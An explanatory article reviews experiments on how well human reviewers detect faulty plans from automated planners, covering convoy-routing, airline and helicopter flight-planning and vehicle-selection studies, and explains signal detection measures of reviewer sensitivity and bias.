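# How well people catch errors when they review a machine's plan

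## What does reviewing a machine's plan involve, and how is error detection measured?

An automated planner is a computer program that works out a course of action, such as a route for a convoy, a division of tasks among drones or a diversion for an airliner. Where a bad plan could kill people or lose money, organisations often have a human reviewer who approves, changes or rejects the plan. This protects people only if the reviewer notices when a plan is wrong. Many of the experiments on this kind of review are decades old and used simple planners. Some newer ones use large language models, but the reviewer's job is much the same.

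*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes a typical version of the job. Volunteers supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles (a crewed ground vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone) along a preset route. Icons on a map marked possible trouble ahead, such as dense fog, heavy traffic or a threat. Messages from a commander confirmed the danger or reported that it had cleared. As the convoy neared a marked area, a software agent called RoboLeader proposed a detour, and the operator (the usual word for a reviewer who also supervises vehicles) accepted it or kept the convoy on its original road. RoboLeader's proposals were right 66% of the time. The rest, about a third, were faulty plans, meaning plans with a mistake that should lead the reviewer to reject or correct them.

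The operators also watched camera feeds for threats around the convoy and answered questions about the situation. Sixty people completed the first of the two experiments, and three others fell asleep during their sessions.

In that first experiment the map showed nothing about the detour. Operators could check whether the reason for leaving the road still held, but not whether the detour was any safer. In the second experiment the map showed events on both routes. The researchers also varied the agent's transparency, which is how much it shows of its goals, reasoning, expected results and uncertainty. One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change, a second also saw the reason, and a third saw the reason and when the underlying information had arrived.

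### How a plan differs from an alert

A plan contains many claims, most of which depend on each other, whereas an alert or a classification contains one, usually about the present, such as that an engine is on fire or that a scan shows a tumour. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) gives two ways a language model's plan can fail. A step may violate its preconditions (what must be true before anyone can carry it out), or the plan may not achieve the goal.

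One of the planning problems in that paper is a standard exercise called gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms. To pick up a ball, the robot must be in the same room as the ball and have a free gripper. Suppose the fifth step of a plan leaves the robot in the first room, the sixth doesn't move it, and the seventh has it pick up a ball in the second room. None of these steps looks wrong when read alone. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to track where the robot is and what it holds, line by line. A plan that misses the goal can be even harder to catch, because a ball can end up in the wrong room when every step is possible.

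Reviewers also have to predict future conditions. Wright and colleagues use the psychologist Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The first two are often enough to check an alert, but checking a route also requires projecting what conditions will be when the vehicles arrive. For example, a detour around fog that was sound when the planner proposed it is pointless if the fog lifts before the vehicles get there.

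When a plan has several goals, such as speed and safety, a reviewer may reasonably prefer either a fast, exposed route or a slow, safe one. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, an experiment in which a person directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle, the agent offered a top recommendation and a second one for every mission, so reviewing meant comparing two plans. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, describe an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which people under a time limit had to choose a missile to redirect to a target. They often picked one that was good enough for the mission but not the best available. Whether that counts as an error depends on the standard, which the experimenter has to set before counting errors. Researchers usually avoid this problem by using plans with a definite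 right answer, which makes the results clear but leaves out many of the doubtful plans that reviewers meet at work.

A language-model agent can turn a correct step in an approved plan into a wrong action. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), for example, users edited a step-by-step plan for an everyday task, and the model then converted each main step into a specific action with its details filled in.

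### Consent and exception

Reviewing arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after a person approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless a person objects in time. Chen and colleagues reproduce a widely used ten-level scale of automation that puts these at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto it. The convoy task was at level 5. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction in AI oversight between a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, and one "on the loop", who monitors and intervenes on exceptions.

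When a reviewer is distracted, management by consent holds up every plan, including sound ones, while management by exception lets every plan through. The difference shrinks once approval becomes a habit, because a reviewer who clicks "accept" without reading gives no more protection than one who lets the veto period run out. The arrangement also affects what an experiment can record, because under management by exception a reviewer who doesn't respond may have looked and found nothing wrong, or may never have looked.

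### How a faulty plan gets past a reviewer

Some faulty plans come from brittleness, a planner's tendency to give poor plans in situations its designers did not model. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) opens with a real case of this kind, although the system involved issued checklists and was not a full planner. In November 2010, an engine of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart soon after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. For more than 90 minutes, the crew worked through the many alerts and actions on the monitoring display. Because its logic could not take account of the wider situation, the display often directed them to repeat the same actions, even as a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. The crew caught the problem only after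 spending a great deal of time on these instructions. They then set the list aside, worked out what was still functioning, and landed safely.

Researchers use three overlapping terms for how human reviewers go wrong. Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer seen. For example, a reviewer shown a route around a mountain may consider small changes to it but never think of going around the other way. Automation bias is following a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence. Chen and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Manzey and others in which an automated aid sometimes misdiagnosed a system fault, and about half the participants followed the wrong diagnosis. Complacency is becoming lax about checking. Wright and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, associate it with dividing attention among several tasks and with systems that have been consistently reliable.

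All three can produce the same observation, an approved faulty plan, and so can a fourth cause that involves no lapse. Wright and colleagues point out that operators may side with an agent because they recognise that they know too little to overrule it, as when they have no information about the detour. To look for complacency, the researchers recorded decision times as well as decisions, and treated a quick answer as a sign of little deliberation. This is reasonable but loose evidence, because a reviewer can also be quick from practice or slow from confusion.

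### Measuring detection

The most direct measure is the detection rate, the share of faulty plans that reviewers reject or correct. A reviewer who rejects every plan scores 100%, so the detection rate needs to be read alongside the false rejection rate, the share of sound plans that reviewers reject.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed for studies of perception, combines the two rates in a way that separates skill from caution. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard account. Applied to plans, it runs like this. Each plan leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty plans arouse more of it on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer rejects any plan whose suspicion passes a threshold. Two quantities then describe the reviewer:

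d' = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(detection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d' ("d prime"), is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average suspicion aroused by faulty plans and by sound ones. If d' is zero, the reviewer cannot tell them apart. Response bias, c, is the position of the reviewer's threshold for rejecting a plan. With the formulas written this way, a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to reject plans, and a negative c means the reviewer is inclined to reject them. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses these meanings.

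In an invented example, 10 of 100 plans are faulty, so the error prevalence (the share of proposed plans that are faulty) is 10%. The reviewer rejects 6 of the 10 faulty plans and 9 of the 90 sound ones, so the detection rate is 0.6 and the false rejection rate is 0.1. The z values of these rates are about 0.25 and −1.28, which makes d' about 1.5 and c about 0.5. Of the 85 plans the reviewer approves, 4 (4.7%) are faulty. The table compares this reviewer with three other invented reviewers who see the same 100 plans.

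| Invented reviewer | Faulty plans rejected (of 10) | Sound plans rejected (of 90) | Decisions that are right | d' | c | Faulty plans among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 6 | 9 | 87% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 of 85 (4.7%) |
| More suspicious | 8 | 23 | 75% | 1.5 | −0.1 | 2 of 69 (2.9%) |
| More discerning | 8 | 9 | 89% | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2 of 83 (2.4%) |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 (by convention) | not defined | 10 of 100 (10%) |

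The reviewer who approves everything is right 90% of the time, the best score in that column, but catches no faulty plans. Percentage correct is therefore a poor measure when faulty plans are uncommon. The suspicious and discerning reviewers have the same detection rate, but the suspicious one is no better than the first reviewer at telling faulty plans from sound ones. The suspicious reviewer catches more errors by having a lower threshold for rejecting plans, and so also rejects 14 more sound ones.

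Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The cause is usually a change in their threshold for calling an item faulty, so a remedy meant to sharpen their perception would fail.

Error prevalence also changes what a rejection is worth. In the example, 6 of the first reviewer's 15 rejections are justified. If only one plan in 100 were faulty and the reviewer's two rates stayed the same, about one rejection in 17 would be. (The rates may well not stay the same, since rare errors can change how people review.)

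The measures assume that suspicion follows a bell curve for both kinds of plan, with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread especially doubtful, and testing it requires reviewers to rate their confidence as well as accept or reject each plan. Small numbers of plans also cause problems. If an experiment contains six faulty plans and a participant rejects all six, the detection rate is 1 and its z value is infinite. Researchers then adjust the figures, for instance by adding 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of plans in each category, which turns 6 out of 6 into 0.93. Even with this sensible adjustment, one lucky catch changes the result a lot when there are so few plans.

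d' and c also cannot show whether a reviewer read the plans. Suppose the first reviewer in the table approves half of all plans without reading them. The hit rate and false-alarm rate both halve, d' falls to about 1.1 and c rises to about 1.1. The reviewer then appears less able and more lenient, although the change comes from the unread plans.

Researchers have been slow to apply these measures to human review of automated decisions. Wright and colleagues reported d' for the operators' side task of spotting threats on camera, but gave counts of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections for the route decisions. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight depends on reliable error detection and propose using signal detection theory to study it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) takes up the idea and argues that two decision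 aids can lead to the same overall performance but different patterns of error among their users.

### Terms that clash

The term "correct rejection" has two opposite meanings in this literature. In Wright and colleagues' work and other studies of transparency, it means rejecting a faulty plan. In signal detection theory, it means correctly reporting that no signal is present, as the textbook chapter *Chapter 8 Signal Detection Theory* explains. If the signal is a fault in the plan, a correct rejection in this second sense means approving a sound plan.

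| What the reviewer does | Term in transparency studies | Term in signal detection theory |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a faulty plan | Correct rejection | Hit |
| Approves a faulty plan | Incorrect acceptance | Miss |
| Rejects a sound plan | Incorrect rejection | False alarm |
| Approves a sound plan | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection |

Some papers also reverse the coding. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice and a false alarm is accepting incorrect advice. For the same decisions, this reversal leaves d' unchanged and flips the sign of c. But the paper counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the machine's, so its figures are not directly comparable with rates calculated over all plans.

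### Caught at all, or worse than without the machine?

A detection rate measures how many faulty plans reviewers stop, but not whether they would have done better without seeing a plan. Testing that requires an unaided baseline, which is how well people perform on the same problem without a machine's plan. Studies often conflate the two questions, although their answers can support different conclusions.

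The first invented reviewer let 4 of the 10 faulty plans through. Suppose people working alone would produce a bad plan on 15 of the same 100 problems, but on only 1 of the 10 where the machine fails. The planner probably helps over the whole set, provided the reviewer replaces the rejected plans reasonably well. But it does harm on those 10 problems, because the reviewer accepts at least four bad plans, while someone working alone would produce only one. A brittle planner could easily produce this pattern, since a person may readily understand situations that its designers overlooked. The experiments on flight planning made this kind of comparison.

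The baseline can also help show how much the advice influenced people. Some of the data that *Beyond AI advice* draws on doesn't include what people thought before they saw the machine's answer, so the analysis compared them with a control group that had no AI. If 20% of the control group chose a certain wrong answer, and 50% of the other group chose it after the machine recommended it, the advice raised that share by 30 percentage points out of a possible 80, an acceptance rate of about 38%. A raw count would have put agreement with the machine at 50%, which includes people who would have made the mistake anyway.

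In the convoy experiments, "baseline" refers to the condition in which RoboLeader recommended a detour without giving a reason. Because operators in that condition still saw the machine's proposal, comparing them with the other groups can show whether explanations reduce wrong acceptances, but not whether operators would have chosen better routes without RoboLeader.

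## Does seeing the machine's plan first change what people notice?

Unlike the convoy experiments, an older experiment on airline flight planning included a group that planned without a proposal from the computer. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 pilots reroute flights around bad weather with a program called the Flight Planning Testbed. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

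Each pilot sat at two screens. One showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, the current weather and a one-hour forecast. The other listed the altitude, turbulence and fuel for each part of a route, and let the pilot compare up to four routes by arrival time and remaining fuel. Ten pilots used each of three versions of the program:

- In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer filled in the altitudes, fuel and times.
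- In the request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route that met them.
- In the automatic version, the pilot had both of these tools, but the computer also displayed a route of its own at the start, which it had calculated to avoid all turbulence and precipitation.

The sketching group provides a rough unaided baseline. It is only rough because the computer still did the fuel arithmetic for them.

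All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud as they went. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the route that the automatic version proposed (or, in Cases 2 and 4, went the same way around the storm). It also shows how many drew up detailed routes in more than one direction.

| Case | Route proposed by the automatic version | Chose it: sketching, request, automatic | Drew up more than one direction: sketching, request, automatic |
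|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North, close to the storm | 2, 9, 9 | 4, 0, 0 |
| 2 | North, with tailwinds | 6, 9, 10 | 8, 5, 4 |
| 3 | East, between two severe storms | 1, 3, 4 | 5, 3, 9 |
| 4 | North of an isolated storm | 5, 5, 7 | 6, 5, 9 |

### When the computer's route was sound

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms lay across the route of a flight from the Portland area to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north of the storms. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 flew the one it gave them, which passed close to the storms' forecast edge. Two of the 10 sketching pilots picked that route, and six stayed farther north. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 0.4% of the time.

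Layton and colleagues trace the difference to one decision partway along the northern route, where the pilot could carry on past the storm or start turning south towards the destination. The sketching pilots had to choose each leg themselves, so they zoomed in on this part of the map. There they saw how near the southern turn came to the storm, and several wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved farther north than forecast. Nearly all the other pilots looked at the finished route on the national map, where it seemed clear of the weather, and accepted it.

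The researchers had made much the same mistake. Before the experiment, they predicted that an automatic suggestion might make pilots think less about whether the forecast was right. But they did not realise this would matter in Case 1 until the sketching pilots chose a different route.

The computer's route in Case 1 changed what the pilots looked at, but the case doesn't show that it harmed them, because none of the northern routes was a bad choice. Case 2 shows a benefit. A flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, could pass a line of storms on either side. The southern storm looked smaller on the map, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern one had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the ten never looked at the wind map.

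Only three of the ten pilots in the request group looked at the winds, fewer than in the sketching group, yet nine went north. Most of the group therefore chose the better route without checking the winds, which were the main reason it was better. This did no harm in Case 2 because the computer's route was good.

### When the computer's route was poor

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with storms scattered over a large area. Some reached 43,000 feet, well above the aircraft's limit of 33,000. Layton and colleagues chose real weather data for which they knew the program would give a poor answer, because its calculations treated the forecast as certain and did not allow for storms growing or drifting. When set to avoid all turbulence and precipitation, the program proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms. When the pilot allowed light turbulence and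 light precipitation, it proposed a western route, which the researchers considered much more reasonable. The eastern route was more dangerous, despite the stricter safety settings, because summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable and the gap could have closed.

One pilot in the sketching group, three in the request group and four in the automatic group chose the eastern route. Every pilot in the automatic group saw this faulty plan at the start, so the group's detection rate on it was 60%.

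The easy explanation is that four pilots accepted what was on the screen without thinking. But nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group drew up a route in another direction, so at least three of the four who took the eastern route must have worked out an alternative first. (The comparison with the other groups probably flatters them a little, since they began with one route already drawn.)

One pilot in this group started by comparing the computer's proposed route with the original, before looking at the weather. He then sketched a western route and checked it for turbulence. The forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet in the last third of the flight, so he dropped the western route and took the computer's. In the interview afterwards, he said he would prefer the western route to the one he had chosen.

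Several pilots in the automatic group followed this pattern, and Layton and colleagues see two faults in it. First, the pilots rejected the western route on a single criterion, without weighing its advantages and disadvantages against those of the eastern route. Second, once they had ruled it out, they saw no other option and fell back on the computer's route. They showed no sign of asking how reliable the forecast was around the eastern route.

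A pilot in the request group also found turbulence late in his western route, but he raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it. He compared two versions of the route and chose the western one, noting that he might have to change it later as the weather developed.

The pilots' check was also unlikely to rule out the eastern route. The computer had chosen that route because the forecast showed no turbulence along it, so looking for forecast turbulence would always favour it over the western one. The mistake was trusting the forecast, and to find it a pilot had to consider something the program had left out of its calculations. More generally, reviewers who apply the same criteria as the planner will tend to agree with an optimised plan, however carefully they check.

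Anchoring fits these pilots better than automation bias. They did look at evidence, but they looked for faults much more in the alternative than in the route they had started with. Layton and colleagues are wary of such labels, arguing that knowing which map a pilot looked at, and why, is much more useful for deciding what to change in the program than calling the pilot "overreliant".

### Drawing the route yourself is not always safer

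The sketching pilots did better in Case 3, but some of them still chose badly. The one who took the eastern route had no suggestion from the computer. He had zoomed in on the area around Denver, where the forecast showed storms to the south, and chose his route one navigation point at a time. This took him east, and he never compared the whole eastern route with a western one. He, too, said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

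In Case 1, a close-up view led pilots to notice a danger that was easy to miss on the national map, but in Case 3 it kept one sketching pilot from seeing the larger choice. Another sketching pilot went east around the entire storm, which used 24% more fuel than the western route, and two others each made six attempts before settling on a route. Some pilots also lost track of which weather they were looking at and planned the first part of the flight from the forecast instead of the current map.

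Layton and colleagues therefore reject the simple rule that designers should limit automation to keep people involved. Whether extra involvement helps depends on what the work leads people to look at.

In Case 4, the version of the program made little difference. A single storm stood near the route from Albuquerque to New Orleans, with only a few sensible ways around it. The northern route was slightly quicker, but the storm was drifting toward it. Seven pilots in the automatic group went north, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance. Ten of the 30 pilots went south, which added about three minutes and used about 2% more fuel but kept them farther from the storm's likely path. Both choices were defensible, so this case doesn't show whether people catch errors. It suggests that a proposal has less influence when people can easily think of the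 main alternatives themselves.

### How strong is the evidence from the pilots?

The main result in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues' longer report on the same 30 pilots, is that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots out of ten against one out of ten. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.30, which means that if the designs made no difference, a gap at least this unusual would still turn up about 30% of the time. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for the choices in Case 3.

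The evidence that a proposal influences pilots is much stronger than the evidence that it harms them. In Case 1, 18 of 20 pilots took the computer's exact route, while only two of ten sketching pilots found the same one. The evidence of harm comes only from Case 3, which involved a single faulty plan. It is believable because the pilots' spoken comments show the same failure to question the forecast in both cases.

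The order of the cases causes another problem. The computer had already given the automatic group two good routes before Case 3. Some may have accepted the third route because the first two were good, rather than because they saw it before thinking about the problem. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights and follow their progress from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) reports on the pilots and dispatchers together. It concludes that a computer's recommendation that arrives early in people's own work on a problem can change how they understand the situation and judge the alternatives. When the recommendation was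 poor, it could strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

The two groups bring the total to 57 people with professional knowledge of the task, so the conclusion is more secure than it would be with the pilots' results alone. It still rests on one program and one set of four cases.

### Does it help to plan first?

The pilots' results only slightly support the idea that it helps people to work on a problem before they see the machine's recommendation. Pilots in the request group got a route from the computer only when they asked for one, so they could study the weather first. Three of them still chose the eastern route, compared with four in the automatic group.

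*Weasel*, by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder (2003 or later, judging by its citations), tested the remedy directly in military planning. The Weasel program was a simple planner that listed the ways an enemy might arrange its forces. The user entered assumptions about the enemy's mission, units and habits, such as whether it would cover every route an attacker could use. The program then generated every arrangement that fitted those assumptions and its own fixed rules. Its main advantage over a person was that it worked through the combinations systematically, whereas even experts sometimes missed some.

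Eighteen US service members, nine from the Army and nine from the Air Force, each planned for three scenarios. They used a different method for each one:

- They planned by hand, then saw Weasel's set of arrangements and had to pick either their own set or Weasel's.
- They planned by hand, then saw Weasel's set and could revise their own.
- They saw Weasel's set first and then made their own, copying from Weasel's if they wished.

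Hayes and colleagues varied the order of scenarios and methods between participants. Two evaluators with Army experience then scored every set on a scale of 1 to 10, and their scores agreed closely.

In the third scenario, Weasel's set was faulty because it left out every arrangement in which the enemy covered all the approaches, and the evaluators gave it a very low score. Participants' average scores in this scenario still rose slightly with Weasel's help, though chance could easily explain the increase. Across all three scenarios, Weasel's help improved scores significantly, mostly among the 13 less experienced participants.

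The average scores do not show, however, that some participants copied an omission Weasel had made. Only one participant left out the same arrangements when planning by hand. More did so with Weasel's help, but the number is unclear. Hayes and colleagues first put it at three of 18, then refer to "the five who made the omission", three of them experts. Adding the participant who made the mistake by hand to the first figure gives only four, which does not explain the difference. If five is correct, three of the study's five experts and two of the 13 others made the omission.

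Hayes and colleagues report that four of the five people who copied the omission had planned by hand before they saw Weasel's set, and conclude that planning first did not protect people as it seemed to in flight planning. These numbers are too small to show that. Two of the three methods began with planning by hand, so if the researchers spread the methods evenly, 12 people planned first and six saw Weasel's set first. In that case, four of the 12 copied the omission, compared with one of the six. Even if the order made no difference, about three of the five copiers would have planned first. Planning first could have been useless or moderately helpful.

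Even so, the four cases suggest how planning first can fail. Since only one person left out the missing arrangements when working by hand, most of the four had probably included at least one of them and then dropped it after seeing Weasel's set. The first method would have made this easy, because anyone who preferred Weasel's set had to take all of it. Planning first gives reviewers their own answer to compare with the machine's, but they also have to trust that answer when the two disagree.

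### Is a single plan more misleading than an incomplete set?

Weasel's faulty answer seemed to do less harm than the flight planner's. Weasel gave people a set of options with some missing, whereas the flight planner gave them one risky route. Hayes and colleagues suggest the harm differed because a single risky plan may be more dangerous than an incomplete set of options.

There are good reasons to think that seeing the machine's plan first changes what people notice. A reviewer who receives an incomplete set of options can keep them all and add what is missing, while a reviewer who receives one bad route has to reject it and find another. But a missing option is easy to overlook because nothing on the page looks wrong, so the reviewer has to think of it unprompted.

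The contrast between the two studies is also weaker than it looks, since they measured different things. Hayes and colleagues compared average quality scores, while Layton and colleagues counted the pilots who chose a particular bad route. An average can stay level while a few people do much worse, if others do a little better. The results are similar when we count the people who made the machine's mistake in each study. In Case 3, one pilot in ten made it without a proposal and four in ten made it with one. In Weasel's third scenario, one person made it by hand, and three or five of the 18 made it with help. The two studies also differed in their tasks and participants, so neither can show whether the form of the answer made the difference.

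A later experiment with helicopter pilots comes much closer to a fair test, because it presented the results of the same calculation in two ways. In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022) had eight pilots fly a simulated helicopter to a series of targets while avoiding circular areas of bad weather and using as little fuel as possible. The planner was again simple. It considered only routes with a single turn, checking about 20,000 possible turning points between the helicopter and the next target to calculate which routes were safe and how long each would be.

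Each pilot flew with three displays. The baseline display showed the helicopter, the targets and the weather, and drew only a straight line to the target. The advisory display drew the shortest safe route the planner had found. The constraint-based display shaded the whole area where the pilot could safely turn, with rings marking each extra kilometre of travel. The pilot then picked a turning point.

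Friesen and colleagues created two situations that the planner could not handle. In one, the shortest route ran through a gap between two areas of bad weather and needed two turns, so the planner only offered longer routes around both. In the other, a new area of bad weather appeared during the flight, and the best way around was now on the other side. The pilots could see the new area on the map, but the planner's calculations did not include it. The researchers had told the pilots that new weather might appear, but had not emphasised it.

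The eight pilots each faced both situations with every display, so there were 16 decisions per display. They found the best route 14 times with the baseline display but only six times with the advisory display, a statistically significant drop. With the constraint-based display, they again found it 14 times, even though that display relied on the same flawed calculation.

This supports Hayes and colleagues' explanation and narrows down what "the machine goes first" means. With both the advisory and the constraint-based display, the pilots received the planner's output before deciding, but they did worse only when that output was a finished route. The constraint-based display may have helped because it showed many options, or because the pilots had to look at the map to choose among them. The experiment does not separate these two effects, and the second is very close to what happened with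 the sketching pilots in Case 1.

Friesen and colleagues use the engineer Jens Rasmussen's decision ladder, a diagram of the steps from noticing a problem to acting on it, to describe how this could work. A pilot who takes every step notices the bad weather, judges where it lies, thinks of possible routes, compares them, chooses one, works out where to turn and then flies it. The advisory display lets the pilot go straight from noticing the problem to flying the proposed route. The skipped steps include judging where the weather lies, which would reveal new weather in the way.

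The constraint-based display also allows shortcuts, but they are smaller, and part of the display remains useful when the planner is wrong. The rings still show the correct extra distance to any turning point, so the pilot can use them to plan around new weather. With the advisory display, the pilot can't repair a faulty route and has to discard it and start again.

The ladder was part of the analysis of the displays, not a record of each pilot's thinking, so it explains the result less directly than the spoken comments do in the flight-planning study. In both accounts, though, part of what a reviewer notices comes from building a plan, and a finished plan removes the need to build one.

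The experiment had only eight pilots, each of whom made two decisions with each display. Finding the best route is also a stricter standard than catching a dangerous one. A pilot who missed the gap between two storms flew farther than necessary but stayed safe, so the ten decisions that fell short with the advisory display should not be counted as near-accidents. But the task was easier than real flight planning, because the pilots knew the planner's limits and the better routes were simple enough to see on the map. Friesen and colleagues expected any harm to be greater in complicated situations, where people would find it harder to think of a route that the planner had missed.

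The pilots said they preferred the advisory display, especially for the unusual situations, where it had led them to worse decisions.

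## How often do operators of several uncrewed vehicles approve a faulty plan?

In a 2024 experiment, students supervising several uncrewed vehicles approved a little over a quarter of the faulty plans they saw. An operator in this role has to judge plans for every vehicle and may have only seconds for each plan, whereas the pilots in the flight-planning experiments looked after one aircraft at a time.

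Much of this research tests whether operators do better when the machine shows its reasoning. Many experimenters use a model called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, which sorts the information a machine shows into three levels. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered, and level 3 adds its predictions and how uncertain they are.

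The same paper argues that showing the agent's reasoning helps because operators often know things the agent doesn't. Suppose an agent keeps a boat away from part of the coast because of a storm, and the operator has just heard that the storm has passed. A display that shows only the route gives the operator no reason to connect the detour with the storm. If the display lists the storm as the reason for the detour, the mistake is much easier to see.

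### The base-defence experiments

Mercado and colleagues tested this idea in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, published in 2016. Each participant completed 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of transparency. The agent offered two plans for each mission, and its top plan was wrong in three of every eight missions. As in the boat example, the top plan was wrong because of information from outside the agent, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent.

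Participants performed better as transparency increased, and they also trusted the agent more. They didn't take longer to respond or report a heavier workload.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar task, in which participants defended a base with a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. The agent was again simulated. The simplest display showed a map with the vehicles and their proposed routes. A second display added the agent's reasoning, and a third also added the uncertainties in the plans. Participants again performed better with more transparency, and their trust matched the agent's reliability more closely. But this time they took longer to respond, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. The best way to present such information was still a research question in 2023, when Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues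 published *Agent transparency in mixed-initiative multi-UxV control*.

Participants in the 2016 experiment could improve their overall performance without catching more faulty plans, because five of the eight top plans in each block were sound and they could accept more of those. Individual detection rates are also coarse, because with only three faulty plans per block, each person could score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% for a given display.

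In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five early studies for the Australian defence department, including the 2016 experiment. Operators generally did better when they could see the agent's reasoning, but in some of the RoboLeader convoy experiments they did worse when given even more information.

### A recommender that was wrong a quarter of the time

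The clearest figures come from a group of Australian experiments with a simpler task. In the most detailed, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024), 131 undergraduates each chose a vehicle for each of 200 search missions. For every mission, the screen showed two vehicles, which could be on land, at sea or in the air. A decision aid called the Recommender named one as Plan A and the other as Plan B. The student had 25 seconds to choose between them.

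Which vehicle was better depended on how quickly each could arrive, how easily others could detect it, and how much fuel it would use. The weight of each factor changed from mission to mission. Conditions along the way, such as rain, could also raise or lower a vehicle's values for these factors.

Suppose speed counts for 80% of the decision. The first vehicle would take 10 minutes and the second 12, but rain on the first vehicle's path adds four minutes, so the second is faster. If the Recommender doesn't account for the rain, it will recommend the first vehicle as Plan A. In the experiment, the Recommender chose the wrong vehicle in 25% of missions because it either missed a condition like this or got the size of the effect wrong.

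With low transparency, students saw how much weight the Recommender gave each factor but not how it had used the figures, so they had to work out the answer from the map and the list of conditions. With high transparency, they also saw bar graphs of the Recommender's calculations, with a symbol for each condition it had taken into account. In the rain example, they would see evidence of the mistake, because the bar for the first vehicle would show 10 minutes with no rain symbol above it, although the map showed rain on the route.

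Each student completed 100 missions with each display.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 72% | 73% |
| False rejection rate | 14% | 9% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Response bias, c (positive means reluctant to reject) | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

The graphs made students faster and more accurate overall, but did not help them catch more of the faulty plans. Accuracy improved only because students rejected fewer sound plans. Detection rates also varied widely between students, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, so a student one standard deviation below the average caught only about half of the faulty plans.

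Even 72% is less impressive than it seems, because a student who ignored the Recommender and tossed a coin between the two vehicles would have rejected half of the faulty plans. Rejecting Plan A also meant choosing Plan B, which was always right in these missions, so the students never had to come up with a better plan themselves. The pilots did have to when they turned down the computer's route. But running out of time counted as a wrong answer, so some of the students' misses may have been slow decisions rather than approvals.

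The experiment also provides a rough baseline for how well the students did without advice. Before using the Recommender, they practised on 20 missions without it and chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time. With the Recommender and the low-transparency display, they were also right about 83% of the time across all missions, based on the rates in the table. The advice saved them two or three seconds per decision but apparently didn't make them more accurate. With the high-transparency display, they were right about 87% of the time.

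In the missions where the Recommender was wrong, students made the right choice only 72% or 73% of the time. If these missions were about as hard as the practice ones, the faulty advice led some students to a wrong answer they would have avoided alone. The practice missions may understate how well students could do without advice, since the students were still learning the task. But the researchers didn't test the same missions with and without advice, so this comparison is only suggestive.

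About half the students also saw a label giving the Recommender's confidence in each plan. They learned in training that "highly confident" meant it was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, and these figures were accurate. These students rejected 74% of the faulty plans labeled "somewhat confident" but only 64% of those labeled "highly confident".

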